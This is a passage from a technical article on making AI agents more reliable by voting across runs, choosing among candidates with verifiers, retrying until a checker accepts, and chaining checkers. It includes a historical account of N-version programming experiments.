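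Mehta also proves that, with 95% confidence, the agreement seen in k runs differs from the agent's true rate of giving its most common answer by at most √(ln(40)/2k). This margin is 0.78 for three runs, 0.43 for ten and 0.30 for twenty. Agreement ranges from 0 to 1, so the margin for three runs is too wide to be useful. Even an exact figure would measure only how often the agent repeats its most common answer, which may be wrong.

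Agreement still predicted failure better than the models' own confidence ratings. On 100 questions, agreement across five runs ranked a random failed task as riskier than a random successful one 65–74% of the time for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama. The confidence ratings did so 48–55% of the time, and chance would give 50%.

The single-author study, accepted by a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, used short tasks with short answers. Mehta also ran the four models five times each on 50 software issues, where runs averaged from 10.5 steps (GPT-5) to 81.8 (Gemini). The models ranked in the same order of consistency as on the short tasks, but he had success rates for only ten of the software issues, so the filter remains untested on software.

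### Choosing the best of several patches

Best-of-N suits software tasks because a verifier can choose between patches even when no two are the same, which voting can't do. Sun and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model, SWE-World-32B, that solved 55.0% of SWE-bench Verified in one run. When they generated eight candidates per issue and let a second trained model choose, the score rose to 68.2%. The score reached only 59.4% and 59.6% when each of two verifiers from other groups chose among the candidates instead.

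A user could not reproduce the 68.2% on a new bug, because the selector's input includes the benchmark's own tests and the reference patch, which is the correct solution from the project's developers. The selector predicts the outcome of the tests without running them. Even with the reference patch, its predictions were correct only 75.4% of the time on a separate set of runs. The two rival verifiers judge a candidate from its trajectory, so the fairer estimate of the gain from eight candidates is 4.4 to 4.6 points. With one of these verifiers, candidates after the fifth added almost nothing.

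Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) measured this more cleanly in *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*. They trained coding agents of three sizes, ran each 32 times per issue on the same benchmark, and had four openly available verifiers choose among the candidates.

| Agent | One run (average of 32) | Best verifier's choice | At least one of 32 correct | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-HERO-7B | 50.0% | 57.9% | 76.0% | 30% |
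| SWE-HERO-14B | 57.4% | 62.6% | 78.4% | 25% |
| SWE-HERO-32B | 60.1% | 64.6% | 79.8% | 23% |

The best real selector raised the largest agent's score by 4.5 points, while a perfect one would have raised it by almost 20. The gap between the chosen candidate and the best available one grew with the number of candidates, because extra runs kept adding correct patches that the verifiers failed to select.

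Even these gains are somewhat overstated, because the table shows only the best verifier for each agent. The verifier that was best for the 32B agent was the worst of the four for the 14B agent, so a user could not have known which to pick. The gain also depends on the baseline. In the main evaluation, the 32B agent averaged 62.2% over three passes without any selection, and using 32 runs and a verifier adds 2.4 points to that score. All these scores count a patch as correct if it passes the benchmark's tests, which sometimes accept wrong patches.

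NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports larger gains from running Nemotron 3.5 Super, an open model with 120 billion parameters, as several agents in parallel and having it verify its own work. The model's score rose from 62.7% to 71.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, and from 24.6% to 34.5% on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks. NVIDIA made these measurements itself. A model that checks its own work may also misread a task the same way twice, and its errors as an agent and as a verifier would then be correlated.

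### The cost of each extra success

To judge whether a gain is worth its price, divide the extra money by the extra tasks solved. Let c be the cost of one run, V the cost of checking all candidates for a task, A₁ the success rate of one run and A_N the success rate after choosing among N. Then

cost per extra success = [(N − 1)c + V] / (A_N − A₁).

The alternative is a single run of a stronger model that costs c′ and succeeds at rate A′, for which the figure is (c′ − c)/(A′ − A₁). Leaving out V and counting in runs gives a lower limit for the methods described so far:

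| Method | Extra runs per task | Gain in points | Runs per extra success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, vote of three | 2 | 2.0 | 100 |
| Llama, vote of ten | 9 | 4.4 | 205 |
| Claude, vote of three | 2 | 0.7 | 286 |
| GPT-5, vote of three | 2 | 0.5 | 400 |
| SWE-World-32B, best of eight (rival verifier) | 7 | 4.6 | 152 |
| SWE-HERO-7B, best of 32 | 31 | 7.9 | 392 |
| SWE-HERO-32B, best of 32 | 31 | 4.5 | 689 |

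The same calculation shows why any reported gain should include the number of runs. A 9.2-point improvement, as on Terminal-Bench, requires 33 extra runs per additional success at four runs per task, but 337 at 32 runs per task.

According to Mehta, three HotpotQA runs cost $0.03 to $0.15, depending on the model, or 1 to 5 cents per run. If a Llama run costs 1 cent, the bottom of the range, voting with three of them costs $1.00 per extra correct answer. Switching from Llama to a single run of Claude raises accuracy by 7.9 points, and each extra correct answer costs about 51 cents even if a Claude run costs 5 cents, the top of the range. A single Claude run is also more accurate than a vote among ten Llama runs.

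Thirty-two runs of the 7B SWE-HERO agent with a verifier solve 57.9% of issues, while a single run of the 14B agent solves 57.4%. Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so if the runs are equally long, the 32 small runs use about 16 times as much computation as the single large one, not counting the verifier's 32 checks.

Ding and Zhang sampled ten patches per issue from a coding agent, discarded any that broke the repository's existing tests, and took a majority vote among the rest. With Devstral Small 2, a small open model, this cost $1.53 per issue and solved 62.2% of the issues. With Gemini 3 Pro, it cost $2.88 and solved 75.4%. Using Gemini 3 Pro for all ten runs therefore costs $1.35 more per issue, or about $10 per extra issue solved.

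One run of Gemini 3 Pro costs about 29 cents, less than a fifth of the price of ten Devstral runs. It is also more accurate if it solves more than 62.2% of issues by itself. Its single-run score would be below that only if choosing among ten candidates had added more than 13 points to Gemini's score. The largest gain in the SWE-HERO experiments was 7.9 points from 32 candidates, so a gain of more than 13 points seems unlikely.

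Two years ago, Brown and colleagues found the opposite, with five DeepSeek attempts beating one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used the benchmark's own tests to pick out the successful patches, and a Claude attempt cost around 24 times as much as a DeepSeek attempt, whereas a Gemini 3 Pro run costs about twice as much as a Devstral run. Running a weak model repeatedly is most attractive when the strong model is far more expensive and a reliable check is available.

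#### Reusing parts of earlier runs

Another way to lower the cost is to start some runs partway through. Ding and Zhang's method, SWE-Replay, makes one full run and stores it. For each later candidate, it either starts afresh or branches off from a stored run, with equal probability. To choose the branching point, it drops runs whose patches broke existing tests and then favours steps reached after opening an unusual combination of files. Among those, it favours steps where the model wrote many paragraphs of reasoning, on the theory that these were difficult decisions. It then restores the files to their state just before the chosen step and lets the agent continue differently.

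On SWE-bench Verified, this cut the cost of ten candidates by 11% to 17% across five combinations of model and agent software. The share of issues solved rose by 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points, which is at most eleven of the 500 issues. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, the saving was only 3%.

Candidates that branch off from the same run share its early steps, including any mistakes, so the final vote may count one mistake several times as if separate runs had made it. Ding and Zhang found that their method led agents to open rarely visited files more often than fresh runs did, which suggests that the search did not become narrower. But agents can open different files and still fail on the same issues, so only an outcome matrix would show whether reuse makes errors more correlated.

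### Verifying only where the runs disagree

Checking an agent's work can cost more than running the agent. In a test on 50 issues, Ding and Zhang had a language model judge rate every stored step to choose where to branch. The judge cost $1.87 per issue, which more than doubled the total cost because the agent's own work cost $1.44. The system solved 27 issues with the judge, 28 with a random choice and 30 with the usual rules. The sample is too small to rank the three options by accuracy.

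A team can save money by running cheap checks first. A repository's existing tests cost little to run, so the team can use them to discard most of the bad patches and pay a model or a person to examine only the patches that pass. The team can also use agreement between runs to decide which tasks need a check at all.

If a reviewer examined only the tasks on which three runs disagree, they would never see the tasks on which all three agree on a wrong answer. The last column of Mehta's figures gives those missed tasks as a share of all tasks.

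| Model | Share of tasks reviewed | Share of the vote's errors among them | Wrong answers never reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 72% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5 | 45% | 67% | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38% | 58% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35% | 38% | 17.2% |

For Gemini, using disagreement to choose which tasks to review is hardly better than choosing at random. For the other three, the reviewer sees well over half of the errors while reading fewer than half of the results.

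The saving has to pay for the two additional runs. Checking every result of a single run costs c + v per task, where v is the price of one check. Running three times and checking only the share d on which the runs disagree costs 3c + dv. The selective method is cheaper when

v > 2c / (1 − d).

With Claude's figures, checking only disagreements saves money only if a check costs more than 3.2 times as much as a run. A judge that reads one trajectory will often cost less than that, and then it is cheaper to run the agent once and check everything. Human review usually costs far more. In an invented example, each run costs 5 cents and a reviewer who catches every error costs $5 per task. Reviewing everything costs $5.05 per task. Reviewing only disagreements costs $2.06, a saving of $2.99, but 7.5% of tasks then go out with an error that nobody has looked at. The saving is about $40 per undetected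 error, so selective review is worthwhile only if such an error costs less than $40.

### Voting at every step

Voting on finished runs doesn't work when tasks are very long. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake is fatal, it completes 1,000 steps without error about once in 23,000 attempts, so there is almost never a correct run to choose. Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, instead vote on each step before the next one begins.

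The test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the system sends the model a separate request containing the current position, the previous move and a fixed strategy for solving the puzzle. The model returns the next move and the resulting position.

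For each move, the system keeps sampling until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose each sample is right with probability p, and assume the worst case, in which all wrong samples give the same wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. Swapping every vote produces a sequence of the same length that ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and the original is (p/(1 − p))^k times as probable. These are therefore the odds that the right answer wins, which gives

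P(step correct) = 1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k].

With p = 0.9 and k = 3, the chosen answer is right 99.86% of the time. For a task of s steps, the probability that every step is right is this value to the power s. Solving for the lead needed to finish the whole task without error with probability t gives

k ≥ ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p).

The average number of samples per step is close to k/(2p − 1). For a 95% chance of finishing without error:

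| Each sample correct | Lead needed, 1,000 steps | Lead needed, 1,048,575 steps | Samples per step, longer task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.8% | 2 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 3 | 4 | 4.1 |
| 90% | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 25 | 42 | 210 |

The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a thousand times longer needs a lead only one vote larger if samples are 99% accurate. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, with a lead of three, and the system completed every move without an error.

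Before counting votes, the system also discards any answer that is unusually long or doesn't follow the required format, and draws another instead of trying to repair it. The rationale is that such answers are signs of faulty reasoning, which may lead several samples to the same mistake. A small improvement in p makes accepting a wrong step much less likely. Suppose 5% of samples are wrong, and the filter removes 4% of all samples, half of them wrong. The error rate among the rest is 3.1%, and with a required lead of three votes, the chance of accepting a wrong step falls by a factor of more than four. The filter requires drawing about 4% more samples.

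The calculation assumes that samples for the same step are independent and that p is above one half at every step, not just on average. If the model is right only 45% of the time on one of the million moves and always makes the same mistake there, a lead of three picks the right answer with probability 35%, so the whole task can succeed at most 35% of the time. Requiring a longer lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win. The misleading refund requests caused the same problem, but here a single such step can ruin the entire run.

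The method also depends on dividing the task into small pieces in advance. With 99% accuracy per step, a block of 69 steps is entirely correct less than half the time, so in the worst case voting on blocks of that length lowers accuracy. The Towers of Hanoi is unusually easy to divide because the strategy is known and each request needs only a few lines of information. Each step also has exactly one right move, so a program can match the votes.

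Most agent work lacks these properties. A refund agent can reasonably open either the order or the courier's log first. In Mehta's logs, two runs of Llama on the same question took the same actions up to the second step only 27% of the time, yet the model answered about 74% of the questions correctly. Requiring a lead of three votes on each action would use many samples on choices that don't affect the result. Step voting works better where a step has one checkable answer, such as reading the delivery date from the log, and just before an action that can't be undone. It needs no separate sandboxes in these cases, because the samples are only proposals and the system carries out the one that wins.

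## Retrying until a checker accepts

Best-of-N completes all N runs before it chooses one. If the verifier gives a plain yes or no, as a test suite does, a system can make one attempt, check it, and try again only if it fails. Most easy tasks then need a single run, and only the hard ones use all N. The danger is a false positive, a wrong result that the verifier accepts, and each retry is another chance to produce one.

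### The false-positive ceiling

Suppose that each attempt at a task has probability a of being correct and passing the check, and probability b of being wrong and passing it. To return a correct result on attempt k, the system must fail the check k − 1 times and then produce a correct result that passes, which has probability (1 − a − b)^(k−1) × a. Adding this up over N attempts gives

P(correct result within N attempts) = a/(a + b) × [1 − (1 − a − b)^N].

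The bracket approaches 1 as N grows. The factor in front of it, a/(a + b), is the chance that an attempt is correct given that it passes. Retrying doesn't change this factor, so it is the upper limit on the success rate. If 30% of attempts are correct and pass, and 5% are wrong and pass, the limit is 30/35, or 85.7%.

| Attempts allowed | Correct result | Wrong result | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
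| 1 | 30.0% | 5.0% | 65.0% |
| 3 | 62.2% | 10.4% | 27.5% |
| 5 | 75.8% | 12.6% | 11.6% |
| 10 | 84.6% | 14.1% | 1.3% |
| Unlimited | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0% |

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) explains what this ceiling means for cheap models. If a stronger model is right more than 85.7% of the time in one attempt, the weaker model can't match it with any number of retries. The ceiling disappears only when b is zero, as with a program that checks formal mathematical proofs.

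*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a single-author preprint, proves that the same formula holds if the system makes all N attempts and then picks at random among those that pass. Stopping at the first pass is therefore just as accurate. In the preprint's simulations on programming competition problems, stopping early used 5–25% less of the budget for about the same success rate.

### Weak tests and weak models

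Stroebl and colleagues measured the ceiling on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each has an extended version, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, with many more tests per task. They used the original tests as the checker and the extended tests to determine whether a program that passed was correct. The models made at least 200 attempts per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

A model's ceiling rose almost linearly with its accuracy in a single attempt, and in many cases the ceiling was below the single-attempt accuracy of GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP+ tasks, more than a tenth of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong. In one typical case, a program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list also turned decimals into whole numbers,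 but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

Iyengar reanalysed these programs and found what looks like the opposite. The share of wrong programs that pass the original tests rises with model ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, to 31% for GPT-4o. The two results are compatible because they use different denominators. Suppose the stronger model is right 90% of the time and the weaker one 10%, and all correct programs pass. The stronger model's false positives are 31% of the remaining 10%, or 3.1% of its attempts, and make up 3.3% of the programs that pass. The weaker model's false positives are 1.5% of the remaining 90%, or only 1.35% of its attempts, but they make up 11.9% of its passes because so few of its programs are correct.

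*Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) found that wrong programs from two models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, tended to fail on a wide range of inputs rather than only on rare ones, so random subsets of the tests caught them about equally well.

A passing result from a smaller model can be more trustworthy than one from a larger model. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people look for solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. On hard competition problems, such solutions made up a smaller share of correct answers for a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model than for Llama-3.1-70B, a general model. More sampling did not remove the problem for either kind of model.

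The programming results come from models released in 2024 or earlier, and Iyengar's reanalysis reuses the same outputs. The formula applies to any model, but a and b need measuring again whenever the model or the tests change. Test suites from real projects also miss bugs. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) covers 212 changes to open-source projects. GPT-4o's versions passed the project's own tests on 124 of them, but a manual inspection of every change found wrong code among the versions that passed.

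### The best number of retries

A wrong result that passes can do far more harm than a correct one does good, for example when it puts a security hole into a product. Let a correct result be worth 1, a false positive −R, and an unsolved task 0. Each attempt the system makes is then worth a − bR on average. For a single task, this value is the same on every attempt, so if attempts cost nothing, the system should either retry without limit or never start. In the example above, the value is positive whenever R is below 6.

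Stroebl and colleagues nevertheless found that the best number of attempts was finite and often below 10, even when computation was free. They drew 200 attempts per HumanEval task, shuffled them 1,000 times and calculated the average reward for each attempt limit. With R = 4, the best limit was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted, and when R is high enough, it is best to make no attempts.

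The explanation is that tasks differ in difficulty. Models solve the easy ones in the first few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a larger share of the passing results is wrong. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has two types of task and values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. It is right 87% of the time on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These values imply the following results, as shares of all tasks:

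| Attempt | Correct and passes | Wrong and passes | Wrong share of new passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 16% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% | 42% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 58% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 62% |

If a false positive does as much harm as a correct result does good, the system should stop after two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, the system should stop after one, and above about five times as much, it shouldn't start. With unlimited retries, 71.6% of tasks end with a correct result and 28.4% with a wrong one. The first attempts would suggest a ceiling of 83.5%, because easy tasks make up most of the early passes. The ceiling for a mixed set should therefore be estimated as the average of each task's a/(a + b).

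More generally, another attempt is worthwhile only while the share of new passes that are wrong is below 1/(1 + R). *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured that share directly for mathematics. It grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic checker accepted a solution, and human experts rechecked a sample of the accepted solutions. The experts found errors in 28% of the solutions that took two attempts, 35% of those that took three or four, and 49% of those that took five to eight. By this rule, a solution from the last group is worth accepting only if a wrong one does no more harm than about the good a correct one does. Two language models that did the same rechecking found roughly half as many errors or fewer, so a team that uses a model as the judge when setting its limit on attempts may set the limit too high.

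The limit of five does not always apply. For the Code Llama and Command models, false positives increased more slowly with the number of attempts, and the best number of attempts was much higher when R was low. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference. The limit also depends on scoring an unsolved task as zero. If a person has to take over when the system gives up, an unsolved task should score below zero, which makes more retries worthwhile.

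Their tests also never rejected a correct program, which makes checking look better than it is when only a few runs are allowed. Iyengar used 492 issues from SWE-bench Verified to examine a language model that scores software patches. With one run per issue, submitting every patch solved 32.5% of the issues. Rejecting patches that scored below 0.5 solved only 25.1%, because the checker rejected some correct patches and there was no second attempt. His planning method skipped the check when only one run was allowed, used a lenient threshold for two runs, and used stricter thresholds for four or more.

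### Tests written by a model

Stroebl and colleagues left open the case where a new bug has no human-written tests and a model writes them instead. Later work suggests that such tests can contain the same misunderstanding as the program they check.

*Verification Trap* (2026) tests this with a false statement in the prompt, such as a claim that the input list is already sorted. Models then wrote fewer tests with unsorted lists, the inputs that would expose a program relying on the claim. The effect appeared on both HumanEval+ and MBPP and at every model size tested. In the formula, a shared misunderstanding raises b. Retrying doesn't help, because each attempt starts from the same prompt.

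Model-written tests can also check for the wrong behaviour. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), 14% to 22% of the tests written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-3 and GPT-4.1 asserted behaviour that the model had invented, depending on the model and the prompt. A correct program fails such a test, which lowers a. Both problems lower the ceiling, and the second also makes the system retry tasks it has already solved.

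*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that tests built mainly from model-generated data miss bugs in human-written code much more often than bugs in model-written code. Human errors are more varied than model errors, which cluster around a few patterns. A test suite that catches most bugs in one model's programs may therefore catch far fewer in code from another source.

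### Checkers in sequence

One way to reduce false positives is to add checks and accept a result only if it passes all of them. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) calls each check a gate and the sequence a cascade. If the gates make independent errors, each one removes the same fraction of the remaining wrong results, so the error rate falls exponentially with the number of gates.

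Han drops that assumption by giving each wrong output its own probability α of passing a gate. An obvious error has a low α, and one that looks convincing to this kind of checker has an α near 1. Nobody observes α directly, which makes it a latent variable. Given α, the gates decide independently, much as repeated samples from one model are independent once the question is fixed. The chance that a wrong output passes k gates is α^k, and its average over all wrong outputs is written m_k. If p₀ is the share of outputs that are correct before any check, and correct outputs always pass, then

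share correct after k gates = p₀ / [p₀ + (1 − p₀) m_k].

In this example, 800 of 1,000 outputs are correct. Of the 200 wrong ones, 10% pass every gate and the rest pass each gate 20% of the time. The first gate therefore passes 28% of the wrong outputs. The table compares this cascade with independent gates that have the same 28% false-positive rate. The last column divides the number of outputs that reach a gate by the number of wrong ones it removes.

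| Gates | Wrong outputs left | Share correct | Share correct, independent gates | Checks per error removed by the last gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 80.0% | 80.0% | – |
| 1 | 56.0 | 93.5% | 93.5% | 7 |
| 2 | 27.2 | 96.7% | 98.1% | 30 |
| 3 | 21.4 | 97.4% | 99.5% | 144 |
| 4 | 20.3 | 97.5% | 99.8% | 713 |
| Unlimited | 20.0 | 97.6% | 100% | – |

Each gate catches a smaller share of errors than the one before because it receives only the errors that earlier gates missed. The first gate passes 28% of the wrong outputs it checks, the second 49%, the third 79% and the fourth 95%. The gates are identical, but the mix of errors changes until almost all that remain are the 20 outputs that no gate of this kind can catch.

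Han calls these a blind spot. If they make up a share B of the wrong outputs, the ceiling for any number of gates is

p₀ / [p₀ + (1 − p₀)B],

which here is 0.8/0.82, or 97.6%. The ceiling depends on how hard the tasks are. If only 20% of outputs were correct, the same three gates would raise that to 70.0%, and no number of gates could exceed 71.4%. A system that retries will therefore get less from its cascade on the tasks that need the most retries.

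Even without a blind spot, the cascade can perform far worse than it would with independent gates. In one of Han's examples, half of the outputs are correct, a gate passes 30% of the wrong ones on average, and the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong output is 0.3. The values of α vary smoothly, and none is exactly 1. After five gates, 95.3% of the remaining outputs are correct, compared with 99.8% if the gates were independent. The error rate is therefore 20 times what it would be with independent gates, and after ten gates it is about 3,000 times as high.

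These are theoretical results. Han tested the estimation methods only on simulated data, so he did not measure how large blind spots are in practice. Iyengar's analysis of eight language model judges suggests that they can be large. The judges assessed 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, and a randomly chosen judge accepted a wrong answer 50.7% of the time. A third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges, compared with the roughly 15% expected if the judges had erred independently at that rate.

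Han recommends replacing some of the gates with a different kind of checker, such as a model from another family, a program that runs the code, or an outside source of facts. In the example with 1,000 outputs, suppose the second gate also passes 28% of wrong outputs but errs independently of the first. Together they reach 98.1%, more than any number of gates of the original kind could reach. Full independence is an optimistic assumption, but the new gate raises the ceiling if it catches any of the 20 remaining errors. Han also cites a 2025 study by Tsui in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when someone else presented them.

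#### Gates that reject correct results

The discussion so far has assumed that correct outputs always pass. Real checkers reject some correct outputs, and a long cascade has many gates where this can happen. Han's second example again starts with half of the outputs correct, and its gates again pass 30% of wrong outputs on average, but they now pass only 67% of correct ones.

With one gate, 69.0% of the outputs that pass are correct. That share peaks at 78.7% with five gates and falls to 62.3% with twenty. In this example, some wrong outputs pass almost every time but few correct ones do, so adding gates eventually removes correct outputs faster than wrong ones. With five gates, only about 18% of correct outputs get through, and the agent would need between eight and nine attempts on average to get one accepted result, before accounting for hard tasks.

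#### Measuring the correlation between gates

A team can estimate the correlation between a checker's verdicts on the same wrong output by collecting wrong outputs from its own agent and running the checker twice on each. If m₁ is the share of all checks that accept the output and m₂ is the share of outputs accepted both times, the correlation is ρ = (m₂ − m₁²) / [m₁(1 − m₁)]. This is the same calculation as for two refund runs.

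For the 200 wrong outputs above, m₁ is 0.28 and m₂ is 0.136, so ρ is 0.29. Two independent gates would both pass only 7.8% of the wrong outputs. The outputs have to come from the agent that will use the cascade, because another model's errors may be easier to catch.

The ceiling is much harder to estimate. Han simulated one checker that always passes a tenth of the wrong outputs and another that passes the same tenth 97% of the time. Only the first has a ceiling, at 91%, but the two gave nearly identical results with five verdicts per output. The difference became clear with 50. Two verdicts per output are therefore enough to show that adding gates of the same kind will help less than expected, but not where the ceiling is.

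### One checker's errors across several attempts

Retrying also relies on the checker's errors being independent from one attempt to the next. The single-author preprint *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, September 2026) tests whether one checker's errors cluster on the same tasks. GRPO is a training method that samples several answers to a question and rewards those that score above the group's average. Xin used 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems, all generated by Qwen2.5-1.5B. The checkers used fixed rules to compare each answer with a reference answer.

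The correlation between errors within a group was 0.53, with a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.56. By the formula for the effective number of votes, eight verdicts on one question carry about as much information on the checker's errors as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation depended on the form of the answer. It was close to zero for answers with units or percent signs, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. A checker that can't recognize one way of writing a square root will probably reject it again on the next attempt.

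Xin warns that part of the clustering may come from differences in difficulty between questions, which also correlate repeated samples from one model. The study does not separate the two causes. Xin computed the correlation from the rules' verdicts and the reference answers, not from the human labels collected for another part of the study. The study covers one small model and short mathematical answers, so the 0.53 correlation should not be assumed to hold for agents.

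Clustered errors harm a system that retries, whatever their cause. In the extreme case, the checker rejects every correct result on a task, so a and the ceiling are both zero, and the system can stop early only by accepting a wrong result. Changing the checker can help when making another attempt can't. On 900 answers that were small numbers, exact text matching agreed with Xin's human labels 76% of the time, while comparing numerical values agreed 99% of the time.

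## Many programs written from one specification

Changing the checker can help because a different checker may make different mistakes. Software engineers have hoped for the same benefit from different programmers since 1978, when Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming. In this method, N teams each write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. All N programs then run on every input, and the system uses the output that most of them produce. Unlike copies of one program, separately written programs might not all contain the same mistakes.

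The method rests on what Avizienis called its fundamental conjecture, that if programmers work independently, two versions are unlikely to contain mistakes that cause similar errors at the same point. If three programs failed fully independently, each on a share p of inputs, at least two would fail together on a share 3p² − 2p³. If each failed once in 1,000 inputs, the vote would have no correct majority on about three inputs in a million.

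### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. The question mattered because pairs of such programs already controlled the wing flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg. Both systems compared the two programs' outputs and fell back to a safe state if they disagreed.

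Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a Pascal program for a simplified missile defence system. The program receives up to 100 radar points and decides whether to launch an interceptor by evaluating 15 mostly geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Each student received 15 worked examples. A finished program had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out the same mistakes from every program.

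Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program that had gone through several million tests. Each run produced 241 true-or-false values, and a run with any wrong value counted as a failure. Six programs never failed. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, or just under 1%.

To find out how many joint failures independence predicts, write p_i for the failure rate of program i. The probability that two or more programs fail on a random input is

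P(two or more fail) = 1 − Π(1 − p_i) − Σ p_i Π(1 − p_j),

where the last product runs over every program j other than i. The first product is the chance that none fails, and the sum is the chance that exactly one does. For a million inputs this comes to 127, according to a recalculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on software engineering data. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

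About half of the 45 faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not at the limited precision the task required. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of 180 degrees but not zero, or zero but not 180. This omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and all 37 inputs that made the second program fail also made the first fail. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical computing, not the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug.

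They did not conclude that N-version programming is useless. A randomly chosen program failed on 0.07% of inputs, while a vote among three failed on about 0.004% on average. That is a large improvement, though the failure rate is still far higher than independence would predict. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) also point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

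### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and several of his former students objected that the experiment had tested careless classroom programming and not their method. Knight and Leveson answered them in 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics called the programs low in quality and the 200 acceptance tests inadequate. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had also tested their own programs, and that the results were better than in the critics' experiments. In one of those experiments, a single program failed on 27% of inputs and a vote of three programs failed on 20%, although the inputs may have been unusually hard. Knight and Leveson also rejected the objection that their six-page specification left little room for diversity, answering that a short specification leaves more room. The critics' 64-page specification prescribed algorithms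 and intermediate results, so their programs were nearly copies of one design.

The critics also claimed different results. In their experiment with six programming languages, they had found very few identical faults. But two programs can fail on the same input because of faults that look unrelated, and the critics had not reported how often that happened. A NASA group that included one of them later tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

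One disagreement was about what counts as a failure. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that a system gives a wrong result only if most of its programs make similar errors. If they fail in different ways, there is no majority and the system gives no result. Knight and Leveson counted having no result as a failure too, because the purpose of voting is to keep providing service when some of the programs are faulty. Which view is right depends on whether the application has a safe fallback when there is no result. For example, a railway can turn its signals red, and a refund agent can pass the request to a person.

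### Why separate work does not give independent failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained that programs can fail together, even if their programmers share only the task, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives the example of aircraft control software, which is harder to write correctly for landing in severe wind shear than for level flight in good weather.

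Imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a specification, and let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen one fails on input x. Choose two programs separately. On any particular input their failures are independent, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Inputs also arrive at random, so the overall probability is the average of θ(x)² over inputs. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, which gives

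P(both fail) = average of θ² = (mean θ)² + Var(θ).

The first term is the value we would get if the programs failed independently. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. As with repeated runs on the refund requests, one failure is evidence that the input is hard, which makes another more likely.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the formula with five possible inputs. One makes up 99% of use, and no program fails on it. The other four make up 0.1%, 0.4%, 0.45% and 0.05% of use, and 10%, 60%, 70% and 30% of programs fail on them, respectively. A randomly chosen program therefore fails 0.58% of the time. If programs failed independently, two of them would fail together 0.0034% of the time, but in this example they do so 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often. When one program fails, the other also fails 64% of the time.

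The published counts from the 1986 experiment imply that an average pair of programs failed together on 13 inputs per million. The squared mean accounts for 0.5 of these, and the variance for the other 12.5.

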